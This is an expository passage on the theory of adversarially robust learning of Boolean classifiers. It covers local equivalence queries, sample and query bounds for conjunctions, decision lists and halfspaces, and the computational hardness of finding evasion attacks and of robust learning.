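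### Asking for a counterexample

*When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* introduces a more powerful question, the local equivalence query, based on the equivalence queries that Angluin studied in 1987. The learner submits its current rule h and an example x from its sample. It either learns that h agrees with the target on the whole ball B_λ(x) or receives a string z in the ball where they differ. In the second case, the learner also knows the true label of z, because it is the opposite of h(z).

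If λ equals the attacker's budget, the learner can proceed as follows:

1. Draw a random sample.
2. Query the current rule around each example.
3. After every counterexample, correct the rule and query again.
4. Stop when the rule agrees with the target in the ball around every example.

Here is a run with six variables, a budget of two flips and the target x1 ∧ x4. The only example is 000100, which has label 0.

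| Current rule | Answer | Variables deleted |
|---|---|---|
| x1 ∧ x2 ∧ x3 ∧ x4 ∧ x5 ∧ x6 | 110100 has label 1 | x3, x5, x6 |
| x1 ∧ x2 ∧ x4 | 101100 has label 1 | x2 |
| x1 ∧ x4 | agrees on the whole ball | none |

Without queries, the elimination algorithm would learn nothing from this example.

The method needs few examples because each query tests a whole ball, so a rule with robust risk above ε fails on a random example with probability above ε. The ordinary sample bound relies on this property, which does not hold for robust risk without the queries. With them, the bound for finite classes holds under every distribution, provided the learner returns a member of the class that passes every test. Such a rule always exists because the target passes. For monotone conjunctions with n = 1,000, the bound is about 7,000 examples for a robust risk of 0.1 with 99% confidence, whatever the attacker's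 budget.

The learner also needs only about 8,000 queries. Each counterexample leads it to delete at least one variable, so there are at most 1,000 counterexamples. Once the rule agrees with the target around an example, the learner never has to return to that example, because later deletions only remove errors. For general conjunctions, the paper gives a bound of m + 2n queries.

Gourdeau proves that the dependence on n is unavoidable. For conjunctions and a budget of at least two, there is a distribution under which any learner must make on the order of n equivalence queries on average. For k-decision lists and a budget of at least k, it must make on the order of n^k, up to logarithmic factors.

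### One counterexample against many labels

A singleton is a rule that outputs 1 on exactly one string. Suppose every random example is the all-zeros string, and the target is a singleton whose string is within ten bit flips of all zeros. For n = 1,000 there are about 2.7 × 10^23 candidates, and a membership query that returns 0 rules out only one. But if the learner submits the rule "always 0" in a local equivalence query, the only possible counterexample is the target's string, so one query is enough.

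Gourdeau uses this construction to show that singletons have no efficient robust learner with membership queries of any radius, once the budget grows with n. Singletons do have an efficient robust learner under every distribution if it can use local equivalence queries at the attacker's radius.

In ordinary learning, random examples can replace equivalence queries, because a rule that labels many of them correctly probably has a small standard risk. This doesn't work in robust learning, because the attacker needs only one string in a huge ball that the rule mislabels, and checking strings one at a time will probably miss it.

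### How many examples and queries do other classes need?

The bound for finite classes says nothing about infinite ones, so these need another measure of size. For each target c and hypothesis h, consider the function that equals 1 on x if the attacker can reach a disagreement between c and h from x, and 0 otherwise. The VC dimension of the robust loss, written v here, is the VC dimension of the class of all these functions. A learner that agrees with the target in the ball around every training example needs

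O((1/ε)(v log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)))

examples. The proof is the usual one for VC dimension, with the ρ-expansion of each error region in place of the region itself.

A larger budget can make v smaller. If the attacker can flip all n bits, it can turn any input into any point where the hypothesis and the target disagree. The robust loss is then always 0 or always 1, so v is 1 and a single example is enough. For halfspaces on n bits, Gourdeau shows that v is 2 when the budget is n − 1. The learner must then find the target exactly, so it relies mostly on queries.

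We can bound the number of queries by treating each counterexample as a mistake in online learning. An online learner predicts the label of one string at a time and then sees the true label, and an adversary may choose the strings. The Littlestone dimension of a class is the depth of the largest complete binary tree in which each internal node holds a string, its two branches stand for the labels 0 and 1, and for each path from the root to a leaf, some rule in the class fits the labels along that path. An adversary can walk down the tree and always declare the learner's prediction wrong, so the depth is a lower bound on the number of mistakes. Littlestone's Standard Optimal Algorithm never makes more mistakes than the Littlestone dimension.

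With this algorithm, the learner therefore receives no more counterexamples than the Littlestone dimension. After each one, it may have to check all m examples again, so the number of queries can reach about m times the dimension. For monotone conjunctions the dimension is n, which gives seven million queries instead of the 8,000 above. A tree of depth d needs 2^d different rules for its leaves, so the dimension of a finite class is at most log |C|. For 1-decision lists on 1,000 variables, this bound is about 22,000. But the algorithm has to compare the Littlestone dimensions of huge sets of rules, which is generally infeasible.

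A standard online algorithm for 1-decision lists avoids that computation. It keeps all 4n + 2 pairs of a test and an output in levels, with every pair starting on level 1. To classify a string, it finds the first level with a test that the string satisfies and gives the output of one such pair on that level. If the output was wrong, it moves that pair down one level.

The first pair in the target's list is never wrong, so it stays on level 1. The second is wrong only on strings that satisfy the first test, and for those strings the algorithm uses a pair on level 1. So the second pair never falls below level 2, and by the same argument the i-th never falls below level i. If the target has L pairs, its final "true" stays within the first L levels, and the algorithm never uses a pair below them. Each pair moves at most L times, so the algorithm makes at most (4n + 2)L mistakes.

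For a target with ten tests and a final "true", this is about 44,000 mistakes. If the learner rechecks a sample of 154,000 examples after each mistake, it may need 6.8 billion queries. It can instead test each version of its rule on fresh examples and stop after 153 agreements in a row. With 99% confidence, no version with robust risk above 0.1 passes this test. The learner then needs at most 6.7 million examples and as many queries, for every distribution and budget. Without queries, the best bound given above for 1-decision lists was about 10^18 examples, and held only for the uniform distribution and ten flips.

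### Halfspaces

For halfspaces on n bits, the known bound on local equivalence queries depends on the size of the weights. Suppose all weights are integers, and the absolute values of the weights and the cutoff add up to at most W. The paper uses Winnow, an online algorithm by Littlestone that multiplies or divides weights after each mistake. Winnow makes O(W² log n) mistakes, so the learner needs that many queries for each of

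O((1/ε)(n + min{n, W} log(W + n) + log(1/δ)))

examples. A conjunction of 20 variables has W = 40. The usual way of writing a decision list as a halfspace makes the weights double from each test to the one before it, so for long lists this bound is useless.

The bound on the number of examples covers only halfspaces with such small integer weights, but Winnow may return a halfspace with other weights. Testing each version on fresh examples avoids this gap because that method depends only on the number of mistakes.

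For real-valued inputs and attacks of bounded Euclidean length, v is at most of order n³ for halfspaces in n dimensions, so polynomially many examples are enough. But no finite number of queries is enough. Even in one dimension, where the target is defined by whether x exceeds some cutoff, each counterexample can leave an interval of possible cutoffs. If the attacker can reach the cutoff from every input, any remaining error in the learner's estimate of it gives a robust risk of 1.

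Gourdeau therefore limits the attacker's precision. An input z counts as a counterexample only if the attacker can reach the whole ball of radius τ around z, and h and c are each constant on that ball with opposite outputs. For cutoffs between 0 and B, the best online learner makes at most log(B/τ) − 1 mistakes, which is eight when B/τ is 1,000. For halfspaces, if every reachable input has length at most B, the Perceptron algorithm makes at most B²/τ² mistakes, which is a million for the same ratio.

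An earlier version of the paper claimed that the learner needs only a finite number of queries whenever the unaltered inputs are some distance from the boundary. An erratum withdraws this claim because the attacker may still be able to move inputs arbitrarily close to the boundary.

### How far must a query reach?

If the query radius is one flip smaller than the attacker's budget, it is again impossible for a learner to robustly learn monotone conjunctions under all distributions. Suppose the attacker can flip ten bits, the queries cover only strings within nine flips of an example, and every example is the all-zeros string. The conjunctions of x1 to x10 and of x1 to x11 both output 0 on every string within nine flips, so no query can distinguish them. But the attacker can set x1 to x10 to 1, which makes only the first conjunction true. For at least one of the two targets, the learner's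 expected robust risk is therefore at least 1/2, however many queries it makes. Parities don't have this problem, because any two of them disagree somewhere within one flip of every string.

A smaller radius still helps under the uniform distribution. Suppose an example has at most λ − 1 zeros among the target's variables. If the current rule contains an irrelevant variable, some string in the ball around the example makes the target true and sets that variable to 0, so the query returns a counterexample. The learner can therefore identify the target exactly by querying around this one example. The table gives sample sizes for the running example with 99% confidence.

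| Query radius | Random examples that are enough |
|---|---|
| 1 | 620 million |
| 3 | 1.6 million |
| 5 | 30,000 |
| 8 | 480 |
| 10 | 75 |

In each row, the learner makes at most 1,000 more queries than it has examples. These figures cover targets of up to 27 variables, and for longer targets the robust error is below 0.1 anyway.

A radius larger than the budget can make the answers less informative. Suppose the target is a single variable, the budget is one flip and every example is the all-zeros string. With a radius of 1, the rule "always 0" has only one counterexample, and the position of its single 1 identifies the target variable. With an unlimited radius, the answer may be a string with 500 ones, which leaves 500 candidates. Gourdeau proves that the learner may then need log n queries instead of one.

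### Who could answer such a query?

A person can answer a local membership query by reading an edited email and deciding whether it is spam. Answering a local equivalence query also requires searching for an edit that fools the filter. Gourdeau suggests that someone who can simulate the attacker could do this imperfectly, and compares it to adversarial training, in which developers add successful attacks to the training data.

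A team of testers could do this for a spam filter. Any error they find and label correctly is as useful as a perfect answer. But the guarantee requires that when they find no error, there is none, and nobody can check every possible edit of an email.

The learner can compensate for random oversights by using more examples. If the testers find an error in half of the balls that contain one, independently each time, the learner can test each version of its rule on twice as many fresh examples. Systematic oversights are much worse, because more examples do not help if the testers never try a certain kind of edit. More examples also do not help in the worst case when the query radius is too small.

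For the constant-in-the-ball risk, *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) studies a perfect attack oracle, which finds an allowed change to an input that makes the rule's prediction differ from the original label, or reports that none exists. The learner needs no other description of the possible attacks, so handling a new kind of attack only requires a new oracle.

Queries are easier to answer when the target is a program, because running it on a chosen input gives the label, even if the input would mean nothing to a person. Researchers have used membership and equivalence queries to extract automata, which are simple step-by-step models, from recurrent neural networks.

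## When is computation the obstacle?

The lower bounds for conjunctions and decision lists hold even for a learner with unlimited computing time. Computation can be an obstacle for an attacker, who may know the learned rule but need too long to find a change that fools it. It can also be an obstacle for a learner, because for some classes of rules a small sample contains enough information for robust learning, but no fast algorithm can extract it.

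### Running time of the learners

The elimination algorithm checks each of the n bits once in every positive example. In the running example, with a target of 27 variables, about 23 of the 3.1 billion examples are positive, so the algorithm finds the target with about 23,000 bit checks. It spends the rest of its time skipping negative examples.

Rivest's algorithm takes more computation because it must find a test for which all the remaining examples that satisfy it have the same label. A simple way to do this is to count, for every test, the remaining examples of each label that satisfy it, and to update these counts whenever examples leave the sample. The running time is then roughly the number of examples times the number of tests. For 2-decision lists on 1,000 variables, ordinary learning with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 290 million examples, and each of them satisfies 500,500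 of the two million tests. Adding every example to the counts and later removing it takes about 2.9 × 10^14 steps, or a few days on a single processor that does a billion steps per second.

The number of tests grows like n^k, so the running time increases quickly with k. But the sample bound for k-decision lists grows slightly faster than the number of tests, so the running time is below the square of the number of examples, up to constant factors. Robust learning uses the same algorithms on larger samples, so it also takes polynomial time for fixed k and a budget of O(log n). The 10^18 examples in the best bound for 1-decision lists would take far too long to process, but collecting them would already be impossible.

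For decision trees, by contrast, computing time is already the obstacle without an attacker.

### Finding an attack on a known rule

Suppose a spammer has the filter's decision list and wants to change its output on one email with as few flips as possible. Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025) study the same problem for a different purpose in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*. Someone refused a loan by a model may want to know which features would have to change for a different outcome. Ordyniak and colleagues call a set of features whose change can alter the output a "local contrastive explanation". The smallest such set also gives the attack with the fewest flips, so their theorems apply to attackers as well.

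For a 1-decision list in minimal form, one pass through the list is enough. To make the input exit at a given test, the attacker must make that test true and all earlier tests false. All these tests use different variables, so the cost is the number of tests that currently have the wrong value. The attacker computes this cost for every test with the desired output and picks the cheapest. Take the list

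(x1, 0), (x2, 1), (x3, 1), (true, 0)

and the input 110, on which it outputs 0. An exit at x2 costs one flip, because only x1 has the wrong value. An exit at x3 costs three flips. The attacker therefore changes x1 and gets the output 1.

If the attacker also knows the target and wants a string on which the two lists disagree, it can do the same calculation for each pair of exits with different outputs. This is still fast, because two lists with 1,000 tests each have at most a million pairs.

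With two literals per test, the problem becomes NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm solves it unless P = NP. The proof is a reduction from vertex cover, which asks whether some set of at most ρ vertices in a graph contains at least one end of every edge. Let x_v = 1 mean that vertex v is in the set. For every edge between u and v, the decision list has the test x̄_u ∧ x̄_v with output 0, which is true when neither end is in the set. The last item is (true, 1). The attacker starts from the all-zeros string, where the list outputs 0 if the graph has any edges. With at most ρ flips, the attacker can change the output to 1 exactly when the graph has a vertex cover of at most ρ vertices.

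For a path of four vertices, the list is

(x̄1 ∧ x̄2, 0), (x̄2 ∧ x̄3, 0), (x̄3 ∧ x̄4, 0), (true, 1).

One flip is not enough, because the edges 1–2 and 3–4 share no vertex. Flipping x2 and x3 works. If the target is the rule "always 0", the same flips also succeed under the exact-in-the-ball and constant-in-the-ball definitions, so the problem is NP-hard for all three definitions of robust error.

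### Small budgets make the search easy

The reduction from vertex cover allows the budget to grow with the size of the graph, but a simple search is fast when the budget is small. The strings that exit a k-decision list at a given test are those that satisfy a certain k-CNF formula. The attacker looks for a clause that the current string fails. At least one of the clause's literals must become true, so the attacker tries making each of them true, at most k in total, and repeats the search from each new string.

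If some string z within the budget satisfies the formula, z makes at least one literal of the failed clause true. Flipping that literal brings the current string one step closer to z. So at least one branch of the search reaches z, or another satisfying string, within ρ flips. The search has at most k^ρ branches for each exit.

For k = 3 and ten flips, the search has 59,049 branches per exit, while the Hamming ball contains about 2.7 × 10^23 strings. Trying every exit of a list with 100 tests takes fewer than six million branches. When the budget is log n, each exit has n^(log k) branches, which is about n^1.6 for k = 3. The search therefore takes polynomial time for every fixed k and every budget of O(log n).

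Ordyniak and colleagues prove a bound of the same kind. Their algorithm first makes the chosen test true. As long as an earlier test also holds, it branches on which of that test's variables to change, and it never reverses an earlier choice. Its running time is of order k^ρ times the square of the list's length. They also prove that the problem is NP-hard for general decision lists, whose tests can have any length.

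The problem is NP-hard when tests can have up to three literals, even if the attacker can flip every bit. The proof takes a 3-DNF formula, turns each term into a test with output 1, and then adds a default output of 0. The resulting list outputs 0 on some input exactly when the formula is not always true, and deciding that is NP-hard. With two literals per test, the problem is easy for an attacker with unlimited flips, because each exit corresponds to a 2-CNF formula and there are fast algorithms for 2-CNF satisfiability.

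| Longest test | Unlimited flips | Budget can grow with n in any way | Budget of O(log n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 literal | polynomial time | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| 2 literals | polynomial time | NP-hard | polynomial time |
| k literals, k ≥ 3 fixed | NP-hard | NP-hard | polynomial time |
| Any length | NP-hard | NP-hard | about n^ρ steps by trying every string |

In the last row, trying every string may be close to the best possible. Ordyniak and colleagues prove that for tests of any length, the problem is W[2]-hard when the parameter is the number of flips, ρ. Under a standard assumption, no algorithm runs in time f(ρ) times a fixed power of n, so the exponent of n has to grow with ρ.

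So whenever the budget is small enough to learn k-decision lists from polynomially many examples, it is also small enough to find attacks in polynomial time. As the budget grows, the number of examples the learner needs grows faster than the attacker's search. Under the uniform distribution, each additional flip multiplies the lower bound on examples by four for 2-decision lists and by eight for 4-decision lists, but it multiplies the number of branches in the attacker's search by only two and four, respectively.

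A fast search for attacks also helps the defender. Someone who has trained a decision list and has fresh labelled emails can estimate the list's constant-in-the-ball risk by running the search on each email. For the exact-in-the-ball risk, the search would also need the target.

### Trees and votes

Decision trees are easy to attack. An attacker only has to count, for each leaf with the other output, how many variables would have to change for the input to reach it. Ordyniak and colleagues credit this result to Barceló and colleagues. Nobody knows how to learn trees quickly, however, whereas 2-decision lists can be learned quickly but are hard to attack in general.

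The attacker loses this advantage when trees are combined by majority vote. According to Ordyniak and colleagues, it is NP-hard to find any input on which such a vote changes its output, even if every tree has only two tests. This holds only if the number of trees can grow, because a vote over a fixed number of trees can be rewritten as a single tree of polynomial size.

This matters for robust learners that return a majority vote of many rules. The theorems guarantee that the vote has a small constant-in-the-ball risk if their assumptions hold. But if the rules are trees, checking the vote on a single input may take exponential time in the worst case.

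### Can a defender rely on hard searches?

An NP-hardness proof shows that attacks are hard to find for some rules and some inputs. A defender needs them to be hard to find for the rule in use and on most inputs. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) shows that this is possible for specially constructed problems. The construction starts from any learning problem with a classifier that rarely errs on unaltered inputs but often errs after an attacker changes a few coordinates. It produces a new problem and a classifier for which successful attacks still exist, but an attacker with limited computing time finds them much less often.

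The paper also proves a converse, that if a classifier has any meaningful degree of this protection, then NP must contain computationally hard problems. Anyone who relies on such a defence is therefore making the kind of assumption used in cryptography.

Such a defence has limits. Gourdeau describes results by Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and others for distributions with independent coordinates. If a classifier has a constant standard error, a polynomial-time attack with a budget of order √n can find errors near most inputs without knowing how the classifier works inside. For n = 1,000, √n is about 32, so this result is of little use for a budget of ten flips. But for decision lists with short tests, the branching search finds any attack with ten flips anyway.

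### A problem that only the attacker makes hard

In the cases so far, the attacker has increased the number of examples needed to learn. Gourdeau and colleagues give a reduction in which the attacker increases the computing time needed instead. They start from a class C of rules on n bits that no efficient algorithm can learn, although a small sample contains enough information to identify a good rule. They then change the inputs so that ordinary learning becomes trivial while robust learning remains as hard as learning C.

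For a budget of ρ flips, the new input repeats each of the n original bits 2ρ + 1 times and ends with the label c(x), for a total of (2ρ + 1)n + 1 bits. For n = 100 and two flips, each bit appears five times and the input has 501 bits. The new target takes a majority vote within each block of copies to recover x, applies c to the result and ignores the last bit.

In a small case, n = 2 and the budget is one flip. The original input is 10, and its label is 0.

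| New input | Attack | True label | Output of the last-bit rule | Output after decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 000 0 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 111 000 1 | flips the label bit | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 111 010 0 | flips a copy of x2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without an attacker, a learner can return the rule that predicts the last bit, which always equals the label. This takes no examples and gives a standard risk of 0. But an attacker can flip the last bit of any input, so the rule has a robust risk of 1. Rivest's algorithm may return this rule because it is a 1-decision list, and a larger sample would not help, since the rule is correct on every example.

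A robust learner would have to solve the original problem. Suppose an efficient robust learner existed for the 501-bit inputs. We could then use it to learn C as follows:

1. Take random examples of the original problem. Write each bit five times and append the known label.
2. Give these strings and their labels to the robust learner, which returns a rule h′.
3. To classify a new x, write each bit five times, append 0 and return the output of h′.

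In the last step we don't know the label of x, so the appended 0 may be wrong, but even then the string is only one flip away from the correct new input. With probability at least 1 − ε over x, the rule h′ is right everywhere within two flips of the correct input, so it labels x correctly. The procedure is therefore an efficient PAC learner for C, which contradicts the assumption that C is hard.

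This part of the proof requires flipping only the label bit. The copies make robust learning possible in principle. Two flips can't change the majority among five copies, so every string z the attacker can reach still decodes to x and has the same true label, c(z) = c(x). The conditions h(z) ≠ c(z) and h(z) ≠ c(x) are therefore equivalent, so the exact-in-the-ball and constant-in-the-ball risks are equal and the theorem holds for both.

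### Enough data but not enough time

A learner with unlimited time can decode each example, search C for a rule that fits all of them, and apply that rule after decoding. The resulting classifier's robust risk equals the rule's standard risk, because attacks within the budget do not affect decoding. O((1/ε)(log |C| + log(1/δ))) examples are therefore enough, by the ordinary sample bound for finite classes.

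Suppose C contains 2^256 functions on 100 bits, one for each 256-bit secret key. About 1,800 examples are then enough to reach a robust error of 0.1 with 99% confidence. But trying every key would take more than 10^77 steps, and if the functions are well designed, no known method is much faster.

Gourdeau and colleagues assume that some class C is hard to PAC learn on average, meaning that efficient learners fail on typical targets. Such classes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Most of modern cryptography depends on one-way functions, so this assumption is no stronger than the usual cryptographic ones. In the 2019 version, they assumed only that C is hard to PAC learn. The reduction works with either assumption, because it turns any efficient robust learner for the new problem into an efficient learner for C.

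Membership queries do not necessarily help. If the learner asks for the label of a 501-bit string, the answer is the label of the 100-bit string it decodes to, which a learner for C could get with one membership query of its own. So if C is hard to learn with membership queries, the new problem is hard to learn robustly with them. One-way functions also give classes that are hard to learn with membership queries.

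Local equivalence queries made conjunctions robustly learnable under every distribution, but they add nothing here if the budget is constant and equals the query radius. The learner already knows that every string within two flips of a training example has that example's label. Each training example has only 125,752 such strings, so the learner can check its rule on all of them without queries.

Repeating bits protects against only a small fraction of flips. In the example, the attacker can change 2 of 501 bits, or about 0.4%, and repeating each bit more times never raises this fraction above 1/(2n). An attacker who could flip three bits could change the majority of a single block. Gourdeau and colleagues note that better error-correcting codes tolerate changes to a constant fraction of all bits. These codes spread the information about each original bit over many positions, so changing a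 few of them does not erase it.

### Earlier separations

The idea of writing the label into the input comes from Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn's *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018). They constructed a task that is easy to learn and whose data contain enough information for robust learning, but proved that learning it robustly takes exponentially many statistical queries. In a statistical query, the learner asks for the average value of some function over random labelled examples and gets an approximate answer.

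Most known learning algorithms, including logistic regression and stochastic gradient descent, can work with such answers, so the lower bound applies to them. But it doesn't apply to some efficient algorithms, such as Gaussian elimination, which learns parities quickly from examples even though parities are hard to learn from statistical queries. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn believed no efficient algorithm could solve their task, but they could not prove it.

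Later that year, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, proved that a robust learning task is hard for all efficient algorithms under a standard cryptographic assumption. Their task also has a classifier that withstands changes about as large as the inputs. Degwekar and colleagues (2019) gave further examples under cryptographic assumptions, and Gourdeau and colleagues take their use of error-correcting codes from that work. Gourdeau and colleagues' reduction has a shorter proof and can start from any class that is hard to learn.

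### Why decision lists escape

The reduction does not show that conjunctions or decision lists are computationally hard to learn robustly under log-Lipschitz distributions, because its input distribution is not log-Lipschitz. A log-Lipschitz distribution gives every string positive probability. In the reduction, the copies of each bit always agree and the last bit always equals the label, so at most 2^100 of the 2^501 possible strings occur. The reduction's distribution also depends on the target through the label bit, whereas the positive results for decision lists use a class of distributions that is the same for every target.

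No such reduction can work for a constant budget under log-Lipschitz distributions. Since ρ flips change a string's probability by at most the constant factor α^ρ, counting the strings in a Hamming ball again shows that a polynomially smaller standard risk guarantees a small robust risk. Under the uniform distribution on 501 bits, for example, a standard risk of about eight in ten million guarantees a robust risk of at most 0.1 against two flips. So with a constant budget, a class that is easy to learn under log-Lipschitz distributions is also easy to learn robustly. For conjunctions and k-decision lists with fixed k, the theorems extend this to budgets of O(log n).

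The reduction also needs a base class that is hard to learn, and conjunctions are easy to learn. If C is the class of monotone conjunctions on 100 bits, a robust learner can decode the 501-bit inputs and run the elimination algorithm on the results. About 740 examples are then enough for a robust error of 0.1 with 99% confidence, whatever the distribution of the original inputs.
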